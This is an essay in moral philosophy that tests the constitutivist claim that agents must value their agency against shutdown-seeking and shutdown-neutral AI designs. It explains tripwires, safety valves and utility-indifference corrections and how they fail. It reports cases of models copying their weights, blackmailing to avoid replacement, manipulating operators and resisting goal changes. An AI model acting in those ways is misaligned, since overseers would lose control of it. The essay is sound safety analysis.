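# Agents That Seek Their Own Shutdown and the Constitutivist Claim That Every Agent Must Value Its Agency

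## The constitutivist claim and what would count against it

Constitutivism is the view in moral philosophy that the norms binding every agent follow from what it is to be an agent or to act. An agent here is anything that acts in pursuit of goals, which includes people, on some accounts animals, and possibly machines. Some philosophers in this tradition go further and hold that every agent must value its own agency, meaning its capacity to act. The best-known arguments for this claim come from Alan Gewirth and Christine Korsgaard, who use it as a step towards morality. They argue that since an agent must value its own agency, it must also respect the agency of others if it is consistent.

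AI safety research describes two kinds of system that seem to conflict with the constitutivist claim that every agent must value its agency. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose systems whose only final goal is their own shutdown. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) sets out the problem of designing agents that neither prevent nor cause the pressing of their shutdown button. Both kinds of system would plan and choose, yet place no value on carrying on. If such systems are possible, some versions of the constitutivist claim look false. The claim can mean several things, and we need to distinguish them to see which versions are affected.

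### From chess to agency

Constitutivists usually explain their view with games, especially chess. Luca Ferrero, in his entry for the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), points out that even a terrible move that hands the opponent an easy checkmate is still a move in chess. But someone who slides a rook along a diagonal has stopped playing chess, not merely disagreed with one of its rules, because the rule about rooks follows from what chess is.

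Katsafanas (2018) makes a similar point about aims in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*. A person who moves the pieces legally but makes no effort to reach checkmate or at least a draw is not really playing chess either. On his definition, an activity has a constitutive aim when every instance of it has that aim, and having the aim is part of what makes something an instance of the activity. His second principle, Success, is that if someone aims at a goal, that goal is a standard of success for them and gives them reasons. A player who aims at checkmate therefore has reason to make moves that bring it closer and to avoid moves that put it at risk. If action itself had a constitutive aim, the same argument would give every agent reasons, whatever else it wanted.

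People sometimes play chess intending to lose. Katsafanas replies that they are playing a variant of chess, or a more complex version of it, in which a further aim modifies or overrules the aim of checkmate. A constitutivist could try the same reply for a machine that acts in order to stop acting, though Katsafanas offers it only for chess. But a constitutivist who reclassifies every apparent exception as a variant makes the original claim immune to counterexamples and no longer tells us much about chess players.

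The rules of chess bind only people who have some reason to play, and anyone can stop playing. Constitutivists think this is a decisive difference between chess and agency. In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) argues that nobody can step outside agency in the same way, because every other activity, including chess, is already an exercise of agency. Even a person who asks whether she has reason to be an agent is exercising agency, since she is weighing reasons. David Enoch challenges this step with his objection about "shmagents", beings much like agents that lack the constitutive aim of agency.

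None of this yet requires an agent to value its own agency. Katsafanas counts Sharon Street as a constitutivist, although she describes her view as constructivist. Her view requires only that an agent's values cohere with one another, so it could survive the discovery of an agent with coherent values that cared nothing for its agency. This test could therefore undermine one family of constitutivist claims, but it would undermine constitutivism as a whole only if constitutivism depends on those claims.

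### Thin and thick agency, final and instrumental goals

An agent has thin agency if it chooses means that serve its goals, given its information. On an undemanding reading, a program that searches for the strongest chess move has thin agency. Thick agency also requires the capacity to reflect on one's goals and to act for reasons one endorses. A chess player exercises it when she asks whether the game deserves so many of her evenings, decides that it doesn't, and gives it up. This two-part distinction is a simplification. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes a system's agency by its goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on its surroundings, long-term planning and ability to act for reasons. A system could score high on planning and low on acting for reasons.

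Constitutivists have trouble with both thin and thick agency. Thin agency is hard to escape because anything that pursues goals has it, but it seems to contain too little to yield substantive norms. Thick agency promises more content, but a critic can ask why anyone should be that more demanding kind of agent. Ferrero calls this the problem of the thin basis in an encyclopedia entry. Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, reports the sharper complaint that constitutivists equivocate, arguing that generic agency is inescapable and then drawing their norms from a richer kind that is optional. Walden notes that critics have to establish such a charge against one argument at a time, and that a better constitutivist argument might always turn up.

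The other distinction is between final and instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Someone may want money in order to travel, and want to travel simply because she enjoys it. Self-preservation is the standard example of an instrumental goal in AI safety. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee still has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off before the coffee arrives. Russell thinks this holds for "more or less" any definite objective, and Conitzer takes up the qualification because the goal of being switched off is an exception.

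### Four claims in one sentence

The sentence "every agent must value its own agency" can express at least four claims:

1. Every agent must value its agency as a means to its present goal.
2. Every agent must value its agency while it acts.
3. Every agent must value its continued agency.
4. Every agent must value its agency for its own sake, above its other goals.

Claim 1 nearly follows from the idea of pursuing a goal. Street holds that valuing an end, as opposed to merely desiring it, partly consists in valuing what one knows to be the necessary means to it. If the end requires action, the ability to act is such a means. But this value derives from the goal, and it disappears if the goal will come about without the agent's help.

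Claim 2 does not depend on any particular goal. When someone is still deliberating and has not chosen an end, her agency cannot yet be a means to a chosen end. A constitutivist will say that she still holds herself to the standards of good reasoning, and so already treats her capacity to reason and choose as something to exercise properly. Her commitment lasts as long as she deliberates and acts.

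Claim 3 concerns more than the agent's current action, and an example from Ferrero shows that the first two claims can hold without it. Ferrero accepts that an agent can intentionally give up its agency, for a few hours by going to sleep or permanently by suicide. He argues that the agent must still sustain its agency for as long as it needs to carry out that intention. Such an agent values its agency as a means and while it acts, but it need not want to keep it afterwards. Since Ferrero is defending constitutivism, his concession suggests that agency can be inescapable, in the sense constitutivists need, even if claim 3 is false.

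Claim 4 combines two ideas, that agency has value for its own sake and that this value outranks the agent's other goals. An agent whose highest final goal is shutdown, but which has other final goals, might still give its agency some value for its own sake and be willing to trade it away, so it would contradict only the second idea. An agent whose sole final goal is shutdown appears to contradict both, at least if valuing something for its own sake means having it as a final goal. Some constitutivists may reject that definition and say that an agent can value things that are not among its goals.

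Published statements of the claim are often ambiguous between these versions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, Gewirth held that every agent must regard freedom and well-being as necessary goods, because no agent can generally succeed without them. This reason sounds like claim 1. But he includes life itself under well-being, and many readers will take this to mean that agents must want to go on living, which is closer to claim 3.

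In more recent work in the philosophy of AI, *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya 2026) makes self-preservation the first of five features that a system must have to be a genuine digital agent. The list describes what agents are, and Sekatskaya derives no norms from it there. But like other constitutivist claims, it implies that whatever lacks the feature is not fully an agent. On her account, a system values self-preservation when its internal states carry out plans that require its present functional architecture to continue. A machine working through a long list of tasks to earn its own shutdown would meet that description only until the last task. So her criterion, read literally, supports something like claim 1 and leaves claim 3 open, even though the term "self-preservation" suggests claim 3.

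### What a counterexample needs

All four claims cover every agent, and the word "must" extends them to agents that could exist. A single possible agent that breaks the rule would therefore refute such a claim, even if nobody has built it. Sekatskaya cites an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) in which the language model Claude 3 Opus, in one setting, tried to copy its own weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) out of its developer's control 35 to 80 per cent of the time, against 0.5 per cent in the baseline. Findings like this are evidence about whether existing systems protect themselves, but they cannot show that every possible agent must.

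A counterexample must be an agent in the constitutivist's own sense, be coherent, and fail to value its agency in the sense the particular claim requires.

The agency condition protects constitutivists from easy refutations. If Korsgaard's argument concerns beings that can step back from their motives and ask whether to act on them, then a simple program that seeks its off-switch is not a counterexample, because it has only thin agency. The condition also constrains constitutivists. Someone who has defended the inescapability of agency by counting anything that weighs reasons as an agent cannot later exclude a machine that weighs reasons because it lacks some further quality, which would be the equivocation Walden describes. Nor can a constitutivist define agents as valuing their agency without independent support for the definition, since the claim would then be true by stipulation.

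Some constitutivists make a narrower claim. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics describes a pluralist position on which there are several kinds of agency, and the norms that bind human beings come from human agency, with its particular drives, embodiment and social history. A shutdown-seeking machine is not a counterexample to that view, whatever it values.

Coherence matters because "must" has two readings. It could mean that no agent fails to value its agency, or that an agent that fails to do so is making a mistake by standards it is already committed to. Constitutivists need room for the second reading, since they want to say that people who act badly are still acting. They commonly say that a bad action is a defective action, one that falls short of a standard that applies to it. A constitutivist could therefore accept that shutdown-seeking machines are agents and call them defective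 ones. A machine would refute the claim on this reading only if it disregarded its agency without any conflict among its goals, its beliefs and whatever else it is committed to in acting. Most of the disagreement about these machines is likely to be over whether they meet this condition.

The condition about the sense claimed is easy to forget. An agent that has no wish to continue may still take great care of its abilities while it has work to do. Such an agent is a counterexample to claim 3 but not to claim 1.

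### Four test cases

Four cases cover the main possibilities. Three involve a shutdown-seeking agent, whose only or highest final goal is its own shutdown. The fourth involves a shutdown-neutral agent, designed neither to seek nor to resist shutdown. Shutdown here means the permanent end of a system's operation, because an agent that wanted only a pause might want its agency back afterwards. Goldstein and Robinson observe that a machine seeking temporary shutdown could set up defences to protect itself while it was off.

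In the immediate case, a shutdown-seeking agent can press its off-button now. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to press it, so it needs its agency for only that act.

In the earned case, a shutdown-seeking agent must finish other tasks to gain access to shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson imagine a shutdown button locked in a safe, with access given in exchange for work. Conitzer considers promising the system that its operators will switch it off if it does a reasonable job. Such an agent has reason to maintain its abilities, since a system too impaired to do the work might keep running with no way to get shut down. Its final goal gives it no reason to avoid a breakdown that ends its operation for good.

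In the passive case, the operators will shut the agent down whatever it does, say at midnight. Its goal will come about without its effort, so its agency seems useless to it as a means. It might also never do anything, and a constitutivist could then doubt that it is an agent.

In the neutral case, the agent pursues some other goal, such as making paperclips, and gives no weight to whether it carries on. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Because this agent has no desire to end, it is harder to accuse of working against itself than an agent that seeks shutdown.

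### Related work

Searches of preprints and the wider web turned up no published work that runs this test directly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes at least two literatures on shutdown, one that uses the problem to motivate concern about existential risk and one that develops techniques for making agents behave well when their operators want to switch them off. As far as those searches showed, neither discusses constitutivism. The closest work that starts from a constitutivist argument is a conference abstract from April 2026, *Precautionary Reasoning and AI Survival Strategies*, which applies Gewirth's moral principle to AI agents that resorted to blackmail and deception in simulated companies when they faced replacement. Its author argues that this behaviour is evidence of "ostensible agency" and calls for precaution. Those agents resisted their removal, unlike the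 shutdown-seeking agents discussed above. Gewirth died in 2004, before Goldstein, Robinson and Conitzer made their proposals, so applying his argument to a shutdown-seeking machine extends it to a case he did not discuss.

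## Agents whose final goal is to be shut down

Russell's coffee-fetching machine has a reason to keep running even if it has no attachment to its own existence. In the passage Conitzer quotes, Russell says the same of machines whose goal is to cure cancer or calculate the digits of pi.

AI researchers call this general pattern, in which very different final goals lead to the same instrumental ones, instrumental convergence. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* breaks the argument into steps. For a wide range of final goals and situations, an agent is more likely to succeed if it preserves itself. Agents with such goals are therefore likely to pursue self-preservation, and so to avoid shutdown. The paper objects that an agent may have several final goals. A machine that wants to deliver coffee and to respect its owner's preferences might let the owner switch it off, depending on how it weighs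 the two. To predict that an agent will protect itself, we need to know all its goals, not just one that survival would serve. The argument also covers only "a wide range" of goals, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't support the constitutivist claim about every agent.

A theorem of Thornley's, which the same paper restates, concerns an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. He assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences and cares only about what follows from its actions, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Under those conditions, the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and reliably cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press. The conditions do not favour either preference.

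Current language models mostly stop when told to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded work sessions and gave seven models a way to check that the requests were genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of work. In 12 to 26 per cent of the non-compliant responses, the model said that the task took priority. This is the same reason as in the coffee machine example, though the reason a model states may not be what caused its behaviour.

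### Goldstein and Robinson's proposal

If the coffee machine's final goal is to be shut down, staying on does not by itself serve that goal, and every successful plan ends with the machine off. Much safety research tries to match an agent's goals to human ones, which is difficult because people struggle to state precisely what they want. Goldstein and Robinson instead choose shutdown, a goal that is easy to state and reach but of no use to anyone, and make the agent do something useful before it can reach it. They call this "beneficial goal misalignment".

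The arrangement depends on an "unfriendly environment," in which a barrier in the agent's surroundings or its own design keeps it from shutting down. The designers build the barrier so that the agent can get past it by acquiring a capability they consider dangerous. They may also offer access to shutdown in return for work. An agent that lacks the capability does best by working. One that acquires it can get past the barrier and shut itself down, and then has no further use for the capability. The shutdown acts as a tripwire, removing the agent and alerting the designers that the capability has appeared.

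Goldstein and Robinson doubt that an agent whose final goal is to be shut down would be unusually motivated to develop dangerous capabilities. Such capabilities could help it get shut down, but they help with almost any goal, so other agents would want them too. Goldstein and Robinson add that designers should make doing its work the agent's easiest path to shutdown, so that any other path would require a large leap in ability.

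Goldstein and Robinson also think the goal is easier to specify than most. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by giving it numerical rewards, designers often reward something slightly different from what they intend. In one case, designers who wanted an agent to stack Lego blocks rewarded it for the height of the second block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Shutdown could be defined as the agent's use of computing power falling below a threshold, and designers could train for it by giving a large reward whenever the agent presses a shutdown button. The same goal would work for any task the operators had in mind. But even if the reward specifies the goal correctly, the agent may not learn that goal. Goldstein and Robinson accept that training could instil a different one, and an agent that has learned to press buttons in training may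 not seek shutdown where it sees no button.

Another advantage of shutdown as a final goal is that an agent can't keep trying to make its success more certain after it has shut down, so it has to take any precautions beforehand. By contrast, consider a machine that wants at least a thousand paperclips, maximises expected utility, and always assigns some probability to being wrong. After making a million paperclips, it may be 99.999 per cent sure that it has made a thousand, yet it can still raise that figure by making more or counting again. Goldstein and Robinson call this entrenchment, and they worry that it would drain resources until the machine competed with humanity for them.

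An agent whose final goal is to be shut down might take drastic steps to achieve it. If it feared that a failed attempt would leave it no second chance, it could try to disempower people before attempting shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson answer that people might block an agent that tried this, so a reasonable attempt at shutdown would be more reliable, and that people who noticed the plan could simply let the agent shut down. The first point assumes that humans can still block the agent, while the second holds even if they can't, provided they notice the plan in time.

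### Conitzer's version

In March 2026 Conitzer developed the idea into a "shutdown safety valve", by analogy with a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. In one version, the system's primary goal is to be shut down, and it pursues its secondary goal of being helpful to humans only if it can't achieve the first. Developers would surround the system with a deliberately weak barrier, put a simple and reliable off-switch just beyond it, and enclose everything in the strongest barrier they can build.

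Goldstein and Robinson's agent works only to get access to shutdown, and it would have no reason to continue if work stopped bringing shutdown closer. Conitzer's agent also has a secondary final goal that work serves directly. While shutdown is out of reach, it has the same reason as the coffee machine to keep itself running, but it loses that reason as soon as the switch is within reach. Its two goals therefore conflict over whether to continue, and their ranking determines what it does.

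Conitzer then asks what would have to be true for the method to be provably safe. He represents a system's capabilities as a list of numbers (a vector), so that one system counts as below another if it scores lower on every capability. His informal theorem says that developers will never create a system with dangerous capabilities if, for each dangerous level, there is a lower level such that:

1. any system at or above the lower level can get past the weak barrier;
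2. developers will at some point try out a system between the two levels, and will finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger;
3. that system will immediately get past the barrier and press the button;
4. the developers will then stop building stronger systems.

The theorem holds because developers who built a dangerous system would earlier have tested one between the two levels. That system would have shut itself down, and they would have stopped there. Conitzer offers the theorem to show how much the method needs to be foolproof. Developers have to anticipate every dangerous capability, avoid sudden jumps in capability, and resist the temptation to strengthen the barrier and carry on after a shutdown.

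The third assumption concerns the agent itself, and Conitzer gives several reasons why it could fail. A system trained earlier to complete every objective might put off shutdown until it had also finished its secondary task, perhaps by making large changes in the world. A capable system might begin to care about self-preservation or some other goal that nobody gave it. It might also delay to help similar systems shut down. Some decision theories would recommend this even to an agent that cared only about its own shutdown, because choosing to help would be evidence that similar systems would help it in turn.

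He also worries that a system might waste time looking for a way to shut itself down, but he thinks designers could arrange things so that it soon does better by giving up the search and doing the task. If the agent has to earn its shutdown, it would then want to stop but sensibly spend most of its existence working.

### How a change of rewards reverses an agent's attitude to death

Goldstein and Robinson give their agent the goal of being shut down. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) had already shown, in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, that an agent can seek its own end without being given that goal. They studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent reinforcement learner. AIXI is incomputable, so nobody can build it, but researchers use it to prove results about how such learners would behave.

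At each step, the agent AIXI acts and then receives an observation and a reward. Its model of the world assigns probabilities to what it might receive next, and for technical reasons these may add up to less than 1. If there are two possible observations and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, then 0.1 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions.

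This interpretation fixes the value of death. Leaving uncertainty aside, the value of a future in which the agent receives rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on is

V = (γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …) / (γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …),

where the γs are weights that usually count later rewards for less. V is therefore a weighted average of the rewards. If the agent is certain to die at once, there are no rewards to add up and V is 0. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent behaves exactly as it would if death were a state that it could never leave and that paid a reward of 0 for ever. Nobody has to write that 0 into the agent.

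Two theorems follow for an agent that knows how its environment works. If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death (Theorem 7). If they are bounded and always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available (Theorem 8). Death has a value of 0, and Martin and colleagues assume that the agent always has at least one action whose value is not 0. With non-negative rewards, that action must be worth more than 0, so the agent prefers it to death. When every reward is negative, every way of staying alive is worth less than 0, so the agent prefers death.

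Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.4 at every step while it is alive and 0 once it is dead. It chooses to live. If we subtract 1 from every reward it receives while alive, each step of life is worth −0.6 and death is still worth 0, so the agent chooses to die.

| Rewards | Value of living | Value of death | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4 | 0 | Live |
| Subtract 1 from the rewards of living only | −0.6 | 0 | Die |
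| Subtract 1 from the reward of death as well | −0.6 | −1 | Live |

Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change a reinforcement learner's behaviour, because it lowers the value of every option equally. It changes the behaviour here because the shift doesn't apply to death. If the designers represent death as a state with its own reward and shift that reward too, living is again worth 0.4 more than dying and the agent returns to its old behaviour.

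The shift doesn't change the agent's intelligence, its knowledge or its ranking of possible lives. A life that was worth 0.4 still beats one that was worth 0.3 by the same margin. Only death's place in the ranking changes. In this model, self-preservation depends on how the rewards of living compare with the value of death, and a designer may settle that comparison without noticing by choosing a reward scale from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1. Martin and colleagues say that the range of rewards in a certain sense sets the strength of an agent's self-preservation drive.

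For constitutivists, this implies that skill at choosing means does not by itself make an agent want to continue. The agent in the second row of the table has ideal thin agency and still prefers to be shut down. A constitutivist who relies on a richer notion of agency can reply that AIXI never reflects on its rewards or endorses them, and nothing in the theorems rebuts this. Martin and colleagues warn that it would be naive to expect every agent to behave like their models.

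The agent that seeks death because its rewards are negative also differs from Goldstein and Robinson's. It wants as much reward as it can get, and it chooses death because every alternative is worse. If its designers added a way of living that gave a reward of 0.1 per step, it would choose to live, whereas an agent with shutdown as its only final goal would still choose shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson mention negative rewards as a way to build the shutdown goal more deeply into a learning system, but relying on them would produce an agent whose interest in shutdown depended on how bad its other prospects were.

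The effect is also a nuisance in practical machine learning. Programs that learn by imitation infer a reward function from demonstrations, and many of them wrongly assign a value of 0 to the states in which a task ends. According to *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for such programs, this can bias an agent towards ending its task early or prolonging it, depending on the sign of the learned rewards. The tests include two tiny environments in which the agent can carry on or stop. Each step gives a reward of +1 in the first and −1 in the second, so a program biased towards stopping does poorly in the first and well in the second. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the tendency to prolong a task "survival bias" and the tendency to end it early "termination bias", and warns that an agent with termination bias may find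 a quicker way to end its task than completing it.

AIXI, which has to learn what its environment is like, never observes its own death, so all its evidence comes from occasions on which it survived. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimate of its chance of dying, on the course of action it actually follows, tends towards 0 whatever the true chance is. They don't apply this to an agent that is trying to die. Such an agent, using a method with a one-in-ten chance of working, would take each failure as evidence that the method was useless, and after enough failures it might stop trying even though the odds had not changed.

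### Permanent shutdown, temporary shutdown and pressing a button

"Wanting to be shut down" can describe several goals that lead to different behaviour. An agent that wants permanent shutdown has no use for its abilities afterwards, but it may want to prevent anyone from restarting it, and it can do that only while it is still running. Goldstein and Robinson think such an agent has less incentive to entrench itself than one that wants a temporary shutdown. This seems right, though the agent would still have some incentive to do so.

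An agent that seeks a temporary shutdown may set up the defences mentioned earlier, especially if it has another goal to come back to, such as making paperclips. Goldstein and Robinson also point out that training might accidentally produce an agent that wants to shut down as many times as possible. That agent would need someone or something to turn it back on after each shutdown, so it would value its continued agency more reliably than most.

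Training that rewards button-pressing may also produce an agent that wants to press the button for its own sake. Goldstein and Robinson note that such an agent would have an incentive to disconnect the button and press it without shutting down. Conitzer adds that a machine still running after a press might gather resources to make sure the press had counted, or press the button many more times. If the goal is instead shutdown by any means, the machine may choose a destructive method. He suggests combining the two, so that the goal is to press the button and thereby shut down.

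The agent's behavior also depends on what it counts as its own shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson consider an agent that thinks it ceases to exist whenever it changes. It would achieve its goal at once and keep working as before. An agent that regarded every copy of itself as itself might try to destroy all of them and anything that stood in the way. The question is practical for current systems because one model can run as many instances at the same time.

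Of these agents, only the one that wants permanent shutdown and has no competing goal clearly counts against the claim that every agent must value its continued agency. An outside observer might see the same behavior in every case, a machine trying to turn itself off.

### What the agent still protects

An agent that wants to stop for good may still protect what it needs to get there. If it must earn its shutdown, it needs both its abilities and the good faith of the people who control whether it can shut down. Conitzer observes that an agent seeking shutdown may accumulate power for as long as it can't shut itself down, possibly in order to do so. Like the coffee machine, it has reason to preserve the means to its goal, even though its goal is shutdown.

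The agent may also protect its goal. Suppose its operators decide to replace the shutdown goal with making paperclips. The agent can foresee that it would then stop trying to shut down, which makes achieving its current goal less likely. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it may therefore resist. Their agent may not be especially corrigible, meaning that it may not let people modify its goals, but they regard this as tolerable because it will still let people shut it down. An agent with no interest in its own survival could thus resist changes to its goal, which is a kind of self-protection even if it protects only that goal and not the agent's existence.

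An agent that has to produce paperclips to earn its shutdown might create helpers to speed up the work, and helpers without a shutdown goal could be dangerous. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the agent would worry about its helpers as humans worry about it, and so would have a motive to make them safe. This reply is convincing for helpers that could get in the way of the agent's own shutdown, but the agent has no evident reason to care what its helpers do once it is off.

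In the immediate case the agent has almost nothing left to protect except a working switch.

### The manipulation objection

Nate Soares and colleagues argued in 2015 that agents should not be made to seek shutdown, because they would manipulate people into switching them off. They preferred to make agents indifferent to whether the shutdown button is pressed. Goldstein and Robinson discuss two versions of this objection. The manipulation might harm people, which would make the agent unsafe. Or it might only lead people to keep switching the agent off, so that they get little work out of it. A critic can combine the two and argue that the agent is either unsafe or useless.

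They reply that manipulation shows that building the environment correctly is hard, not that it is impossible. They imagine an agent that is supposed to produce cute pictures of animals but starts producing disturbing ones so that its users will turn it off. After the users do so, the designers change the next version so that misbehaving is a less effective way to get shut down than working. One way to do this is a "slow shutdown", which cuts the agent's computing power until it is almost off and too limited to manipulate anyone or speed up the process. An agent that expected this response might judge that it would be shut down sooner if it did its job. They say a critic would have to show that effective environments are impossible for the objection to be decisive. They are open to that possibility for superintelligent agents, but doubt that it would be easy to argue for it well.

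They treat the remaining drawback as a "safety tax", meaning the benefits people give up in return for safety. A high tax is dangerous because firms may choose riskier designs to avoid it. They suggest using shutdown-seeking agents to test a development process, then switching to agents with other goals for actual use. But the systems people use would then lack the tripwire.

The reply is strong against an agent that annoys people and weaker against one that does serious damage before anyone turns it off. Threats are a particular problem because people may respond to them by switching the machine off, which deters a machine with an ordinary goal but is exactly what a shutdown-seeking agent wants. Operators could limit the damage by promising to shut it down at the first credible threat, but they would then learn to expect threats from every later version. Their best defence is to make honest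 work an easier way to get shut down, which depends on whether they can design the environment well enough.

### When the steps towards shutdown become the goal

Even a careful designer might fail to produce an agent that wants shutdown, because a learning system can come to value the steps towards a goal instead of the goal itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) begins with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A system that learns from her choices can't easily tell which, and common methods of reward learning tend to assign the end's reward to the means.

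Marklund and colleagues use a simple model to show how much damage this can do. An agent moves between three states. The common state has a reward of 0 and usually takes a long time to leave. The second state, a stepping stone, has a reward of −1 per step. The third is the real goal and has a large reward M, after which the agent returns to the common state. Suppose M = 100 and the agent has a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the common state at each step. An agent that keeps moving through the cycle then averages about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the stepping stone 5 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, the full cycle averages about 1.03 per step, while staying on the stepping stone forever averages 5. The agent therefore stays there, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible.

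They prove that even a slight mixing of means and ends has this effect when the final reward is large enough and the agent can collect it only rarely. They also prove that, if people's choices reflect the future rewards they expect, a standard method that learns from comparisons between single moves will entirely mistake a state's value for its reward. An experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) comes close to their model. An agent trained on a learned reward function to play the arcade game Montezuma's Revenge had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Finishing the level would have ended the game, and the agent would have received no more rewards.

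Shutdown has the same features, since an agent can reach it only once. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people want a system to shut down and that it learns to value the steps that lead there. It may then stay on to keep collecting credit for those steps. They argue only that this could happen and report no experiment on shutdown. Even small rewards for the steps might be enough. Suppose shutdown gives a single reward of 100, each step that seems to lead towards it gives 2, and the agent values each later step at 99 per cent of the one before. Taking preparatory steps for ever is then worth 2/(1 − 0.99), or 200, compared with 100 for shutting down now, so the agent never shuts down.

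Marklund and colleagues describe this agent as treating self-preservation as an end in itself. Strictly, it values the steps towards shutdown for their own sake, and it stays on because it can't take them once it is off. Either way, training that was meant to remove the ordinary incentive to survive has produced it. The agent no longer seeks shutdown, so we can't learn from its behaviour whether shutdown-seeking agents must value their agency. But it makes those agents harder to identify, because an agent in the earned case also spends a long time on steps towards shutdown. Operators might not learn which kind they had built until they offered it the switch.

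## Agents designed to be neutral about shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson make their agent accept shutdown by making it want shutdown. An older line of research gives the agent an ordinary goal, such as making paperclips, and tries to make it not care whether people switch it off. Some designers adjust the value of shutdown to match the value of carrying on. Thornley instead wants an agent that has no preference between a shorter life and a longer one, however good or bad either would be.

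### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign that it is turning against humanity. A very capable AI would take control of the explosives first. Armstrong wants to make the AI value its own destruction as much as success. Seizing the explosives would then only complicate its plans, so it would probably leave them alone.

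His method changes the AI's utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how much the AI values it. He picks an event with two possible results, one of which will very probably set off the explosives. He then adds a constant to the utility of every outcome that follows one result, so that both results have the same average utility. The AI then has nothing to gain by making either result more likely, and the designers don't need to understand the rest of its goals.

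*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applies the idea to a shutdown button. In the paper's model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent has one utility function that applies if nobody presses the button and another, which favours shutting down, that applies if somebody does.

Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility from normal work and 2 from shutting down after its shutdown button is pressed, and there is a 50% chance of a press. Its expected utility, the average weighted by probability, is 6. Disabling the button would raise this to 10, so the agent would give up almost 4 units of work to disable it. If shutting down were worth 15, the agent would instead try to get the button pressed, as Soares and colleagues feared agents that seek shutdown would do.

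They remove both incentives with a correction that the agent receives only if somebody presses the button:

correction = (expected utility of normal work if nobody presses) − (expected utility of shutdown if somebody presses)

In the example the correction is 10 − 2, or 8, which makes shutdown worth 10 as well.

| Chance of a press | Expected utility without the correction | Expected utility with the correction |
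|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 6 | 10 |
| 100% | 2 | 10 |

The agent gains nothing by changing the chance that the shutdown button is pressed, and it still shuts down if the button is pressed. By then, its first action has fixed the correction at 8. If the shutdown function assigns 0 to ignoring the button and 2 to shutting down, the agent gets 8 by ignoring it and 10 by shutting down.

A fixed bonus of 8 would not be enough, because the agent's prospects change. An agent that won the lottery and now expected 1,000 from normal work would start to resist shutdown. Under the formula, its correction would rise to 998.

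### Where the correction fails

Soares and colleagues also want the agent to make sure that any other agents it builds obey shutdown commands, but their own proposal does not ensure this. They imagine an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery respond to the shutdown button would reduce the value of normal work from 10 to 9.9. Without that feature, pressing the button would leave the machines running, and the shutdown function assigns this a value of −1,000. The correction then rises to 1,010, so the agent still expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, and it leaves the feature out because including it would lower the expected value to 9.9.

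The correction also gives the agent a reason to make sure the button gets pressed after bad luck. Suppose it will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. It would then work normally only after heads, so normal work is worth 10, and the correction makes a press worth 10 too. The agent therefore expects 10 and builds the arm. For the same reason, it would remove a device that pressed the button after good news, and might try to change programmers who were inclined to press it then.

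Soares and colleagues trace this behaviour to a general result. Until the corrected agent learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it acts exactly like an ordinary agent that is certain nobody will. They think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might stop the agent from manipulating the news, but they find the machinery problem harder to fix. *Human Control* (2023) identifies the same weakness in a more general model, where utility-indifferent agents don't prepare for a shutdown instruction and so may build other agents that ignore one.

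The details of the correction also matter. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a simple version that gives the agent, once it reaches the button, a reward equal to what it would have expected from that point on. The agent may still avoid the button, for instance because it can put the button's parts to slightly better use.

The main limitation for the constitutivist question is that the agent is neutral only about the button. A fire that destroyed its hardware would bring no correction, so the agent would have the same reason as Russell's coffee machine to prevent the fire, unless it could get the button pressed first. An agent that protects itself against every threat except a button press is a poor counterexample to the claim that every agent must value its continued agency.

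### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley proves three theorems about why neutrality is hard to achieve. The first, described earlier, implies that an agent with a preference about whether anyone presses its shutdown button will act on that preference. Besides the conditions already mentioned, the theorem assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers higher chances of better outcomes, and ranks any two options the same way regardless of what other options are available. The theorem does not apply to an agent with no such preference, so a designer might try to build one.

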